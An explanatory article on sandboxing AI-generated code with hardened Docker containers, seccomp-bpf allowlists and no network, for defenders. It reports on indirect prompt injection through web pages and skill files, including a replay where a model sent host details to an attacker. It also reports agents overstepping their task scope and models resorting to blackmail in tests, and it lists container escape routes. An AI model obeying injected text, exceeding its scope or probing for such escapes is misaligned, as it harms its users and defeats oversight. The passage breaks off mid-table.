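# Containing AI-generated malicious code with hardened Docker containers, seccomp-bpf filters and no network

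## What is AI-generated malicious code, and what must a sandbox stop it from doing?

AI-generated malicious code is code written by a language model that, when run, harms the computer it runs on, the people whose data is on that computer, or other machines. Malicious software is decades old, but coding agents are newer. These programs let a model write code, run it, read the output and try again, often without anyone reading the code between attempts. A sandbox is an environment that limits what a running program can read, change or reach. Here, it must keep the damage small even if the program is as harmful as possible.

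A common Linux sandbox has three layers. Docker, a widely used tool for packaging and running software, starts the program in a container, which is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. A seccomp-bpf filter makes the operating system refuse the kinds of request that the program does not need to make. The operator gives the container no network connection.

In an ordinary job, a research team wants to measure how well a model writes data-processing code. A test harness, the trusted program that starts the sandbox and collects the results, runs 1,000 Python programs that the model wrote. Each program gets one input file and must write one result in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Nobody reads the programs beforehand. Most are harmless, but the sandbox is needed because a few are not and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

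### Three routes to harmful code

Someone may ask a model for malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two malware families, aimed at Ukrainian organisations, in which a model had written large blocks of filler code to make the malware look harmless. One of them queried the system's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) analysed 405 samples with some link to AI, a few of which only borrow an AI brand's name. Twelve turned up on computers protected by the security company Palo Alto Networks, and about 97% existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, a public site for scanning suspicious files. The company's sensors cover only its own customers, so the true number of infections is surely higher. More important for containment, McBroom also observes that AI changes how people write the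 code but not how it executes, so a sandbox that can contain malware written by a person can also contain the same malware written by a model.

A model can also write harmful code that its user did not want, because a web page, bug report or software package it read contained somebody else's instructions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 note from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why the problem may never go away entirely. A database engine can keep a user's data separate from the commands it executes, but a language model has no such partition. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

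Measured rates of successful prompt injection vary widely with the model and with where the instructions are placed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest with 464 participants and more than 271,000 attempts, in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed hidden instructions from real GitHub pages against five models. Four never followed them, but a small, fast model did in about one case in five, and in one replay it sent details of its host to the attacker's collector. Small, fast models are the natural choice for agents that run on every incoming bug report.

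The rate appears far higher for skill files, which are instruction documents that an agent loads to learn a task. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) reports about 96% for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and 68–77% for Qwen Code, although that count includes runs in which the agent only showed signs of intending to run the harmful command. One harmful program is enough to cause damage, so even the lowest of all these rates, 0.5%, matters. It would mean five harmful programs if each of the 1,000 came from a model that had just read a hostile page.

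The remaining route does not require an attacker. A script meant to empty a temporary folder can do real damage by mistakenly emptying the folder above it. Chhabra and colleagues point out that a vague request can be enough to produce a dangerous action, and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) names poor security awareness, alongside injection, as a reason agents delete sensitive data. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), cites a measurement in which agents took actions outside the scope of their task at rates of up to 17.1%. Those actions were benign, so the figure measures overreach rather than malice. As evidence of deliberate harm, Chhabra and colleagues cite tests at Anthropic in which models with a goal and some autonomy resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage.

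It makes no difference to the sandbox who or what made the code malicious, because the same instructions have the same effect on the machine.

### Why reading the code first does not settle the matter

No inspection, by eye or with a scanner, can perfectly separate safe code from harmful code, so running only what looks safe is not a full substitute for a sandbox. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour, such as deleting a file outside its own folder. A scanner could reject every program it cannot prove harmless, but it would also reject many harmless Python programs, because Python lets a program assemble function names, and even new code, while it runs.

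In practice, scanners fail for simpler reasons than the theorem. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a failure in PandasAI, a library that turns plain-English questions into Python code and runs it. The library first checked the code for dangerous operations, but NVIDIA's testers got past the check through unvetted libraries that trusted libraries had imported. The maintainers released a first fix in July 2024, and in November the testers showed that it could still be bypassed. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2024-12366. NVIDIA recommends running the code in a sandbox, which the maintainers now support through a container-based extension.

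Lists of forbidden commands are also unreliable. Rashidi reports on ShellSieve, a tool in which a language model proposes and tests ways around such lists. Of the 1,709 lists its developers gathered from GitHub, 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the class of bypass.

Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's security researchers in which the project's files contained no malicious line. The harmful code arrived over the network when the agent ran the set-up, so even a careful reading of the files could not have caught it. A sandbox without a network would have stopped the code from arriving.

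Inspection still earns a place as a supplement. NVIDIA credits it with catching opportunistic attacks and warns against relying on it alone.

### RedCode: running dangerous code in order to measure models

To learn whether an agent will do damage, researchers have to let it try. Earlier tests often had a second language model read a transcript, sometimes from a simulated environment, and judge whether the agent's actions would have caused harm. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) considered these judgments unreliable and built *RedCode*, a benchmark that actually executes the agents' code.

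Each test ran in a Docker container with the files, processes or servers that the task required. The agent acted inside the container, and a script then checked the result. If the task was to delete the system's password file, the script listed the folder to see whether the file was gone. A successful deletion removed the container's disposable copy and left the host's file intact. Each test ended in a refusal, a failed attempt or a successful attack.

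The execution part of RedCode has 4,050 test cases. They come from 1,350 tasks, each presented as code, as a short text summary and as a step-by-step description. Of these tasks, 750 are in Python, with 30 for each of 25 risky scenarios. The other 600 are in Bash, the usual Linux command language, and cover 20 of the same scenarios. A separate part has 160 prompts that ask for malware. Guo and colleagues ran the execution cases on 19 agents, each pairing a language model (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 among them) with one of three agent frameworks.

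The agents seldom refused harmful tasks and often completed them. They refused attacks on the operating system and its files more often than code that was merely defective, and they carried out more harmful tasks when the request was in natural language than when it was in code. Refusal rates on the malware prompts differed sharply by model. An agent using DeepSeekCoder refused 1.3% of them, one using GPT-4o refused 18.1% and one using Claude Opus refused 96.9%.

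The high success rates partly measure carelessness about code quality rather than danger to the machine. Several of the 25 scenarios concern bad programming, such as a poorly seeded random-number generator, and running that code once does no harm.

The 2024 models are out of date, but newer models gave similar results on the same benchmark. In *SkillShield*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six of them and found that, without added defences, they complied with 46–80% of the malicious execution requests. Security instructions covering all the threat classes reduced the attacks' average success rate from 67.4% to between 40% and 44%, depending on how the instructions were derived. The study tested no Claude, Gemini or closed GPT models, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

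Ba, Li and Li (2026), in *CIBER*, adapted RedCode's scenarios to other kinds of attack and confirmed the effect of wording. Attacks succeeded in 62.5% of cases when the input described the code in words and in 48.4% when the input was the code itself. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) found that counting refusals in an agent's text substantially understated the unsafe effects of its actions, which is another reason to keep measuring by execution.

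### From a program to the kernel and back

How can a machine delete a password file and lose nothing? The answer lies in the way programs reach files at all.

The host is the machine, with its operating system, on which the sandbox runs. The core of that operating system is the kernel, which controls files, memory, processes and devices. A process is a running program with its own memory. The processor runs ordinary processes in a mode in which they can calculate but cannot operate the disk or the network card. For that, a process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. When one of the 1,000 programs opens its input file, this happens:

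1. The Python line `open("/data/input.csv")` leads the Python interpreter to call a function in the system's C library.
2. The library puts the number of the system call `openat` (257 on a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine) into one of the processor's registers, puts the memory address of the file name and a few options into others, and executes a special instruction.
3. The processor switches to its privileged mode and jumps to a fixed entry point in the kernel. If the process has a seccomp-bpf filter, the kernel runs the filter here, before the code that opens files, and may refuse the call on the spot.
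4. The kernel follows the path folder by folder, starting from whatever this process has as its top folder, and compares the permissions it meets with the identity under which the process runs.
5. If everything passes, the kernel returns a small number, a file descriptor, which the program uses from then on to read the file. If not, it returns an error code, and Python raises an exception such as `PermissionError`.

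Even a malicious program that no scanner detects must make a system call (step 3) to access a file, start another program or send a message. It is therefore much better to apply controls at the system call than to the source text.

A container works mainly on step 4. The kernel gives the container's processes their own top folder, process list and network interfaces, so `/etc/passwd` inside the container and `/etc/passwd` on the host are two different files. All containers on the machine still share the host's kernel. A virtual machine adds more isolation by running a second kernel on simulated hardware. The program's system calls go to that kernel instead of the host's, but a virtual machine uses more memory and takes longer to start.

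### The threat model

A threat model sets out what the attacker can do and what the defender relies on. Here, any of the 1,000 programs could be the worst Python that a skilled attacker who knows the sandbox's settings could write. The defender trusts the harness, the kernel and the container runtime (usually runc under Docker), which sets up a container and starts its first process. "Trusted" means that the protection fails if any one of these components fails.

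This is deliberately strict for a model that mostly writes non-malicious code. Rashidi explains that a well-behaved model can still do damage if the surrounding system permits it, while an attacker who has taken over a model's instructions gains nothing if the system blocks the action. The operator's settings also count as trusted; Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author, and none deals with mistakes in the policy.

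Against such code the sandbox has to prevent four harms.

- Reading secrets. The host may hold access keys, other people's data and, in a test harness, the correct answers against which it scores the results.
- Changing the host. A program that can write outside its own space can delete files, tamper with the other 999 results or plant something that runs again after the test is over.
- Exhausting resources. A program that fills the memory or the disk, or endlessly starts copies of itself, can stall the whole machine. Carelessness produces this about as easily as malice.
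- Reaching other machines, whether to attack them, to fetch more code or to deliver what the program has read.

A sandbox cannot prevent harm that code causes later and elsewhere, for example when a program encrypts passwords badly and somebody copies it into a real product.

All three layers depend on the kernel to enforce them, and each also depends on something else. The container depends on the runtime to build the restricted view without leaving a gap. Rashidi cites a case where the runtime failed to do this, CVE-2024-21626, a since-patched flaw in runc that let a container escape through a leftover reference to a folder on the host.

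The seccomp-bpf filter is secure only if the kernel code behind each system call it permits has no exploitable flaws and none of those calls can achieve the same effect as a call it blocks.

Removing the network cuts the container off from outside machines only if it has no other way to reach them, such as a folder shared with another service. The running job deliberately leaves one way out, because the harness has to read 1,000 JSON files, some of which were written by hostile code.

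## What does a hardened Docker container take away from a program?

A program in a Docker container is an ordinary process on the host and shows up in the host's process list. Docker controls how much of the machine the process can see, how much of its resources the process can use and which privileges it has. The default settings suit a trusted web server but are too loose for 1,000 programs that nobody has read. About a dozen command-line options fix most of that.

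### What happens when a container starts

The `docker run` command only sends a request to the Docker daemon, a background program that normally runs as root, the Linux administrator account. The daemon passes the work to the container runtime.

Namespaces control what the program can see. A namespace is a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of resource. Docker normally creates six for each container:

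- The mount namespace holds the container's own tree of folders.
- The PID namespace holds its own list of processes. The Python program sees itself as process number 1 and cannot see, or send a signal to, anything outside.
- The network namespace holds its own network interfaces.
- The IPC namespace separates the shared memory and message queues through which processes exchange data.
- The UTS namespace gives the container its own host name.
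- The cgroup namespace hides the container's place among the host's resource groups.

Even with namespaces, the program can read the host's kernel version, processor model and total memory, and it uses the host's clock.

Docker builds the container's folder tree from an image, a read-only package of files that here contains Python and its libraries. It then adds an empty writable layer on top. The program's changes go into that layer, which uses space on the host's disk and disappears when Docker removes the container. The runtime also hides or write-protects some of the kernel's control files under `/proc` and `/sys`.

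Each container also gets a cgroup, a kernel feature that can cap the container's memory, processor time and number of processes. According to Docker's *Running containers*, the daemon sets no memory or processor limit unless the operator asks for one, so a single runaway program can use up the host's memory and processor time. Docker's security overview says cgroups do not stop one container from reaching another's data or processes.

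Finally, the runtime removes privileges. Linux divides the power of root into separate capabilities, such as loading kernel modules or setting the system clock. Of the 41 that Docker lists, it grants the container 14 and withholds 27, including those two. Root inside a container is therefore much weaker than root on the host, but the program still runs as root unless the image or the operator names another user.

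### One hardened command

For program number 421, the harness runs this:

```
docker run --rm --name job-0421 \
  --user 10001:10001 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges=true \
  --security-opt seccomp=/etc/harness/python.json \
  --network none \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=64m \
  --mount type=bind,source=/srv/jobs/0421,target=/data,readonly \
  --memory 512m --memory-swap 512m \
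  --cpus 1 \
  --pids-limit 128 \
  --log-driver none \
  registry.example/python-job@sha256:<digest> \
  python /data/program.py
```

The folder `/srv/jobs/0421` holds only the program and its input file. The harness saves the JSON result that the program prints, so the container needs no writable folder on the host. With `--rm`, Docker deletes the container when the program ends, and every program starts from a clean copy. The digest after the image name identifies the image by its contents, whereas a version tag can later point to a different image. The seccomp and network options turn on the sandbox's other two layers.

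*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends nearly the same settings for model-written code on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. It recommends a non-root user, no capabilities, a read-only root filesystem, an image pinned by digest and resource limits. The paper reports no measurements, so it is evidence of what practitioners advise but not of how well the settings work.

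### User identity and privileges

`--user 10001:10001` runs the program under user and group IDs that should belong to nobody on the host. If somebody mistakenly leaves the correct answers in the mounted folder, in a file that only root can read, the program gets a `PermissionError` instead of reading it. The option does not help if everyone can read the file.

On Linux, an executable marked setuid runs with the identity of its owner instead of the user who starts it. `su` and `sudo` work this way, and many images contain a few such files. The Docker option `--security-opt no-new-privileges=true` makes the kernel ignore this mark for the program and everything it starts, so a hostile program cannot become root by running a setuid tool. It could still become root through a flaw in the kernel, because the option only affects what happens when a process starts an executable.

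`--cap-drop ALL` limits what a process can do if it becomes root in the container anyway. Docker's 14 default capabilities are inactive while the program runs as user 10001, but they remain in its bounding set, which limits the capabilities it and its descendants can acquire. The flag empties that set before the program starts, and the program cannot refill it. The table shows what a root process can do under Docker's default and what it loses when the set is empty.

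| Capabilities in Docker's default set | What a hostile root process can do with them | With the empty set |
|---|---|---|
| `CHOWN`, `DAC_OVERRIDE`, `FOWNER`, `FSETID` | Ignore file permissions or change who owns a file, including on a writable host folder | Ordinary ownership rules apply |
| `SETUID`, `SETGID`, `SETPCAP`, `SETFCAP` | Take on other users' identities, or attach privileges to an executable | Its identity and privileges stay as they are |
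| `KILL` | Stop other users' processes in the same container | It can signal only its own user's processes |
| `NET_RAW`, `NET_BIND_SERVICE` | Forge network packets, or listen on ports below 1024 | It can open only ordinary connections, if there is a network at all |
| `MKNOD`, `SYS_CHROOT` | Create device files, or change its own top folder | The kernel refuses both |
| `AUDIT_WRITE` | Write misleading entries into the kernel's audit log | The kernel refuses |

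A program that reads a data file and prints JSON needs none of the 14 capabilities. Programs that install system packages while they run need some, which is a good reason to install packages when building the image. Datadog's *Kernel capabilities in Linux should only be granted when necessary* describes the same approach for containers in general, which is to drop all capabilities and then restore the ones the program uses. It warns that some network tools stop working without `NET_RAW`.

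A root process with no capabilities can still read and change root's files, because it owns them. The command therefore drops all capabilities and also sets a non-root user. Even with both options, the program can misuse the access that user 10001 has, for example by copying the whole input file into the result.

### Files

`--read-only` stops the program from writing to the container's writable layer. In this job the main benefit is protecting the host's disk, where that layer is stored, because a program could otherwise fill it with junk. Docker's reference for `docker run` also describes a size limit for the container's own files, but with the common `overlay2` storage driver it works only on a host disk with one particular format and mount option, so `--read-only` is simpler. The option does not stop the program from reading files in the image, so the image must not contain access keys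 or answer files.

Many harmless programs need a place for temporary files. `--tmpfs` gives them 64 MB at `/tmp`, which is held in memory and erased when the container stops. A program that tries to write more gets an error. The `noexec` setting prevents programs from directly executing files saved there, but Python can still run a script from `/tmp` because the file being executed is the Python interpreter.

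Operators tend to forget a second writable area, the 64 MB of shared memory that Docker provides at `/dev/shm` even when the root is read-only. Adding `--ipc none` removes it, but Python programs that use the `multiprocessing` module's locks or queues will then fail. Leaving `/dev/shm` in place does little harm here because both writable areas count towards the container's memory limit.

The `--mount` option gives the program access to one host folder. Such mounts are writable by default, and `readonly` at the end of the option stops program 421 from altering its own input or leaving files on the host. The program can still read every file in the folder that its user has permission to read, so the harness should create a fresh folder for each job and copy two files into it, instead of mounting a project folder full of other files.

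A program can also fill the host's disk by printing forever, because Docker normally copies everything a container prints into a log on the host, and the default log format has no maximum size unless the operator sets one. `--log-driver none` prevents this by turning off the log. The harness still receives all the output, so it has to stop reading after, say, one megabyte.

### Memory, processor time and number of processes

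With `--memory 512m`, the kernel kills a program that keeps allocating memory once it reaches the container's limit, and the host keeps running. If the operator sets only `--memory`, Docker also allows the same amount of swap, which is disk space that the kernel uses as slow extra memory. Setting `--memory-swap` to the same value as `--memory` prevents the container from using swap. The limit applies to each container separately, so a harness that starts too many at once can still exhaust the host's memory. For example, sixty-four containers at 512 MB can use 32 GB.

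`--cpus 1` stops the program from taking up every processor core and slowing other programs on the machine. The similar-looking `--cpu-shares` only sets priorities for when containers compete, so a hostile program running alone could still use every core. Even with `--cpus 1`, a program can use its one core to mine cryptocurrency for as long as it is allowed to run.

`--pids-limit 128` stops a fork bomb, a program that endlessly starts copies of itself, from growing past 128 processes. Threads also count toward the limit, and numerical libraries such as NumPy may start one for every core on the host, so a much lower limit breaks harmless programs on large machines. The limit has no effect on a single process in an endless loop.

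Docker's older `nproc` control looks similar but is a poor choice here because Linux applies the limit to all of a user's processes across the host. In Docker's example, four containers run under one user with a limit of three processes, and the fourth fails to start. If all 1,000 programs run as user 10001, one hostile program could use up the shared limit and make the other 999 fail, and they would then appear in the results to be badly written.

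### The time limit belongs to the harness

None of these options ends a program that simply waits. `docker run` has no option for a maximum running time. `--stop-timeout` only sets how long Docker waits after a stop request before it kills the container. A `cpu` limit caps processor time in seconds, but a sleeping program uses none, so it never reaches the limit.

So the harness has to enforce the time limit. It records when job 421 started and runs `docker kill job-0421` after 60 seconds. The kernel then kills process 1 in the container and every other process in the same PID namespace, so no background copy survives. With `docker stop`, a hostile program could ignore the request to exit and run for another 10 seconds.

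A common mistake is to put the timeout on the `docker run` command, for example through Python's `subprocess.run`. That kills the command, but the container keeps running because the Docker daemon manages it. With a working limit, 1,000 programs that all hang take about an hour when run 16 at a time. The limit cannot undo anything a program does before it is stopped.

### What root inside the container means outside

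By default, user IDs are the same inside and outside a container, so root is user 0 in both. If a root process in the container reaches a host file through a careless mount or a flaw in the runtime, the kernel treats the process as the host's root when checking the file's ownership.

A user namespace maps user IDs in the container to different IDs on the host. In the example in Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace*, user 0 in the container becomes user 231072 on the host, user 1 becomes 231073 and so on. Host user 231072 is not a real account and owns nothing of value, so a root process that escapes the container has no special rights. Under this mapping, program 421 would run as host user 241073.

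Docker leaves this feature, called `userns-remap`, off by default. Its documentation recommends running programs as an unprivileged user where possible, and using the mapping for containers that must run as root. For the hardened command, the mapping adds a second safeguard in case a process becomes root despite the other options. The operator must set file permissions so that the translated user can read the input, and images already on the machine become unavailable until Docker loads them again. The daemon also applies one mapping to all its containers, so the mapping protects the host from them but does not separate them from each other.

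With `userns-remap`, the daemon still runs as root. In rootless mode, as Docker's *Rootless mode* explains, both the daemon and the containers run without root privileges, which limits the damage from a flaw in the daemon or the runtime. Root inside the container then corresponds to the ordinary user who started the daemon. That user may own source code, access keys and the answer files. A harness in rootless mode should therefore have its own account with nothing else in it, and should still use `--user`.

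Rootless mode can also quietly disable part of the hardened command. Docker's *Tips* says that `--memory`, `--cpus` and `--pids-limit` work only if the host uses version 2 of cgroups together with systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems. Otherwise Docker ignores all three. Even on a suitable host, an ordinary user can typically limit only memory and process counts by default, so `--cpus` may not work until an administrator changes a setting. If `docker info` shows `none` as the cgroup driver, the limits are not in force. *Tips* suggests older per-process limits as a substitute but says that a program in the container can disable them, so they are unsuitable for hostile code.

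On a machine that runs only this job, rootless mode is probably the better choice, provided the operator checks the limits. The defender then no longer has to trust a daemon that runs as root.

### Settings that cancel the isolation

An operator can undo all of this with one option, usually while trying to make something work.

Privileged mode (`--privileged`) turns on every capability, switches off the default seccomp profile and the AppArmor and SELinux restrictions, makes kernel control files writable and gives the container access to all the host's devices. These include the disk that stores the host's files, and a program that can use the disk directly isn't confined by the container's separate folder tree. Docker warns that a privileged container "is not a securely sandboxed process" and can take control of the host. People mostly use the option to run Docker inside Docker, which is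 tempting when an agent needs to build containers. If a program needs one extra privilege, Docker advises adding only that capability.

**The Docker control socket.** The Docker daemon receives commands through a socket, a special file to which other programs connect. Some tools need this socket mounted inside their container, and the `--use-api-socket` option also mounts it. A program that can reach the socket can use the daemon, which normally runs as root, to start another container with any options, including one with the host's entire disk mounted and writable. The restrictions on the first container do not apply to the second. Mounting the socket read-only does not prevent this, because connecting to a socket does not count as writing to a file. Removing the network does not prevent it either, because the connection does not use the network.

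The harness is also a target because it needs the Docker socket to start containers. Docker warns services that start containers on request to check the parameters carefully, since a malicious user could otherwise make them create arbitrary containers. The model that wrote program 421 should not be able to choose the image, the mounts or any other option.

**Writable host folders.** Anything the program writes to a folder shared with the host remains after the container is gone, and something outside the sandbox may later run it, so the program doesn't need to break out of its container. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists the usual files: shell start-up scripts, which run when a user opens a terminal, and the configuration files and hooks of coding tools, which often run outside any sandbox. Having all the programs share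 one results folder is a milder version of the same error, since it would let one program rewrite the other 999 results.

Sharing the host's namespaces does less damage. With `--pid=host`, for instance, the program can see every process on the machine. Podala Narasimha ranks host namespaces, privileged mode and host mounts among the most direct routes from a compromised container to the host.

A container does not normally receive the host's environment variables, which are named settings that a program gets when it starts. But the Docker option `-e API_KEY`, with no value given, copies the host's current value into the container, where any program can read it.

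### What AppArmor and SELinux add

A Linux security module (LSM) adds a check separate from those based on user identity, capabilities and namespaces. When a process opens a file or performs another sensitive operation, the kernel also consults a policy that the administrator has loaded, and being root is not enough to override a refusal. AppArmor, the usual module on Ubuntu, bases its rules mainly on file paths. SELinux, the usual one on Red Hat systems, labels every process and file and decides which labels may interact.

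On a host with AppArmor, Docker automatically applies a profile called `docker-default`, which its AppArmor page calls "moderately protective". *AppArmor security profiles for Docker*, a copy of older documentation, shows why: the profile starts by allowing all files, network use and capabilities, then forbids mounting file systems, reading kernel memory and changing various kernel settings. User 10001 without capabilities cannot do most of those things anyway, and Docker acknowledges that its LSM templates overlap greatly with capabilities. The profile is most useful when an operator makes a mistake, such as later adding the capability that permits mounting because a tool requires it. In that case, `docker-default` still blocks the mount.

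AppArmor does not separate the 1,000 containers from one another. In *How extensively does AppArmor lock down Docker containers?* (AppArmor mailing list, 2016), Jamie Strandboge pointed out that every container runs under the same profile, which protects the host but does not distinguish between containers. SELinux can give each container its own pair of category numbers. If program 421 reached a file labelled for program 422, the kernel would refuse access even though both programs run as user 10001.

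AppArmor and SELinux both depend on how the host is set up. On Red Hat systems, the operator must also turn on SELinux support in the Docker daemon, and the program cannot read `/srv/jobs/0421` until the operator gives the folder a label that containers may read. Setting `label=disable` removes the read error, but it also removes the SELinux protection. Rootless mode does not support AppArmor, according to pcmagik's set-up notes. The hardened command runs without an error on a host with neither module, so the operator has to check that one is active. On an AppArmor host, `aa-status` lists the loaded profiles and the processes they cover. `docker-default` should be in enforce mode, because in complain mode AppArmor only logs violations.

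## How does a seccomp-bpf filter decide whether to allow a system call?

A seccomp-bpf filter acts when a program's system call enters the kernel, before AppArmor or SELinux. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a Python program that reads a file and prints JSON needs only a fraction of them. The filter can block the rest so that a hostile program cannot exploit flaws in them.

The filter is a small program. For each system call, it receives a fixed-size record and returns a number that determines what the kernel does with the call. It cannot change the call, and it stores nothing about earlier calls.

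### What the filter can see

According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp* (2025), the record holds the call's number, the processor architecture, the instruction pointer (the address of the machine instruction that made the call) and up to six arguments. The table shows its contents on a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine when program 421 opens its input file and when a program creates a socket, the endpoint a process needs for network communication.

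| Part of the record | Opening `/data/input.csv` | Creating an internet socket |
|---|---|---|
| Call number | 257 (`openat`) | 41 (`socket`) |
| Architecture | x86-64 | x86-64 |
| Instruction pointer | An address in the C library | An address in the C library |
| Argument 1 | A code for "start from the current folder" | 2, the address family for IPv4 |
| Argument 2 | The memory address of the file name | The type of socket |
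| Argument 3 | Options, such as read-only | The protocol |
| Arguments 4 to 6 | Permissions for a new file; the rest unused | Unused |

The record is 64 bytes long. It does not include the user's identity, the program's name or any text, not even the file name.

### The filter program and its verdicts

The "bpf" in seccomp-bpf stands for Berkeley Packet Filter, a small instruction language that programmers first used to select network packets. A filter in this language can load a value from the record, compare it with a constant, jump ahead and return a decision. It cannot jump backwards, so it has no loops and always finishes. The kernel checks the filter before installing it and rejects it if it is invalid.

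The possible verdicts, from the highest precedence to the lowest, are these:

| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| `KILL_PROCESS` | Ends the whole process |
| `KILL_THREAD` | Ends only the thread that made the call |
| `TRAP` | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal, which the program can handle |
| `ERRNO` | Skips the call and returns an error number |
| `USER_NOTIF` | Holds the call while a supervisor process decides |
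| `TRACE` | Notifies a tracing process, such as a debugger, which can skip or change the call |
| `LOG` | Writes a log entry and runs the call |
| `ALLOW` | Runs the call |

If a filter returns an action value that the kernel does not recognise, Linux 4.14 and later treat it as `KILL_PROCESS` and terminate the process rather than allow the system call.

The practical choice for the test harness is between `ERRNO` and `KILL_PROCESS`. With `ERRNO`, a program can catch the exception and carry on, which is useful because harmless libraries often try optional calls when they start. `KILL_PROCESS` makes a forbidden call easier to notice. If the main Python process makes the call, Docker reports exit code 159, which is 128 plus the signal number. `KILL_THREAD` is worse than either because the surviving threads may wait forever for the dead one or work on half-finished data.

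### Several filters, and no way to remove one

A process can have more than one filter, because a program in a container may add its own to the one Docker installed. The kernel runs all the filters on each call, newest first, and applies the verdict with the highest precedence. If Docker's filter returns `ERRNO` and the program's own filter returns `ALLOW`, the call fails. A hostile program can therefore tighten its own restrictions but not loosen them.

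This holds for verdicts that make the kernel itself block the call. `TRACE` is weaker because the kernel does not notify the tracer if another filter returns a verdict with higher precedence, such as `USER_NOTIF`. A program that can install filters could use this to bypass the tracer. Kernels before Linux 4.8 also did not rerun the filter after a tracer changed the call. A sandbox for hostile code should refuse forbidden calls with `ERRNO` or a kill verdict and use tracing only for debugging.

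The `seccomp` system call can add a filter but cannot remove one. New processes and threads inherit their parent's filters, and a process keeps its filters when it replaces itself with another executable. If program 421 starts a shell, and the shell starts a compiled tool, the same filter applies to all of them until they end, even if one of them becomes root.

The filter applies only to the processes that inherit it. The Docker daemon does not run under the container's filter, which is one reason the Docker control socket is dangerous inside a container.

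The kernel accepts a filter only from a process that has the powerful `SYS_ADMIN` capability or has already set `no_new_privs`, the kernel setting behind Docker's `no-new-privileges` option. This restriction is needed because filters are permanent, so a filter still applies when the process starts a setuid program. Without the restriction, an ordinary user could install a filter that skips the call for giving up root privileges but reports success, and then start a setuid program under it. The program would keep running as root while behaving as if it had dropped those privileges.

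### From the JSON profile to the installed filter

Hardly anyone writes BPF instructions by hand. The hardened command names a seccomp profile, `/etc/harness/python.json`, and the software turns it into a filter in four steps:

1. The Docker client reads the file and sends its contents to the daemon. Later changes to the file do not affect a container that is already running.
2. The daemon decodes the profile. The function that does this, `LoadProfile`, is part of Moby's *package seccomp*; Moby is the open-source project from which Docker builds its engine. The daemon also drops rules that do not fit the situation, since a rule may apply only on certain architectures, with a certain capability or from a certain kernel version.
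3. runc passes the remaining rules to libseccomp, a library that translates names such as `openat` into the right numbers for each architecture and generates the BPF program.
4. runc installs the filter in the process that is about to become program 421, and then starts Python in that process.

Because of the last step, even a very strict profile has to allow `execve`, the call that starts an executable, or the container never starts. The `no-new-privileges` option lets runc install the filter immediately before starting Python. Otherwise, runc has to install the filter while it still holds its privileges, and the profile must also allow the calls that runc makes while giving them up.

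The profile itself is short in outline:

```
{
  "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
  "defaultErrnoRet": 1,
  "architectures": ["SCMP_ARCH_X86_64"],
  "syscalls": [
    {
      "names": ["read", "write", "openat", "execve", "..."],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW"
    }
  ]
}
```

The filter is an allowlist. Its default action refuses any call that the rules don't allow, returning error 1, which Python raises as a `PermissionError`. Docker's default profile works the same way, with a much longer list of allowed calls. The Linux man-pages strongly recommend allowlists, because a list of forbidden calls goes out of date whenever a new kernel adds a dangerous call.

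On new kernels, an allowlist can break harmless programs by rejecting recent system calls with a permission error. A C library that tries a recent call usually falls back to an older one if the error is "not implemented", but it may not if it gets a permission error. runc therefore adds a few instructions at the start of the filter that return "not implemented" for calls newer than any the profile names, which still blocks those calls but keeps harmless programs working.

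### A worked example: refusing two kinds of socket

Some rules depend on an argument as well as the call number. The first argument of `socket` is the address family, a number that identifies the kind of communication. Family 38, `AF_ALG`, gives programs access to the kernel's encryption code. Family 40, `AF_VSOCK`, connects virtual machines with their host. Suppose the filter has to refuse these two families and allow the others.

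When Docker refused only address family 40, it needed just one rule, which allowed `socket` if the first argument was not equal to 40. In spring 2026 it also had to refuse family 38 (`AF_ALG`), because programs could use it to reach a kernel flaw called Copy Fail. Adding a second rule that allows `socket` if the argument is not equal to 38 would make the filter allow every family, because 38 passes the first rule and 40 passes the second.

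The reason is that separate rules for the same call work as alternatives. If either one matches, the call goes ahead. Writing *a* for the address family, the filter allows the call when

(*a* ≠ 38) OR (*a* ≠ 40).

No number equals both 38 and 40, so every family satisfies at least one of the two conditions. The rule excluding only 40 allows family 38, and the rule excluding only 38 allows family 40. The operator wanted to require both conditions, but putting them in a single rule doesn't work because libseccomp accepts only one comparison per argument in a rule. When runc finds two conditions on the same argument, it splits them into two rules, so meeting either condition is again enough.

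The solution is to describe the allowed values as ranges, because ranges do work as alternatives. The profile needs three rules, each of which allows `socket` if the address family is in one range:

- below 38 (the profile's operator for this is `SCMP_CMP_LT`)
- equal to 39 (`SCMP_CMP_EQ`)
- above 40 (`SCMP_CMP_GT`)

Each rule in the JSON file has an `args` entry that holds the operator, the number to compare with and the argument's position, counted from 0. Socket families 38 and 40 match none of the rules, so the default action refuses them.

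| Address family | Two "not equal" rules | Three range rules |
|---|---|---|
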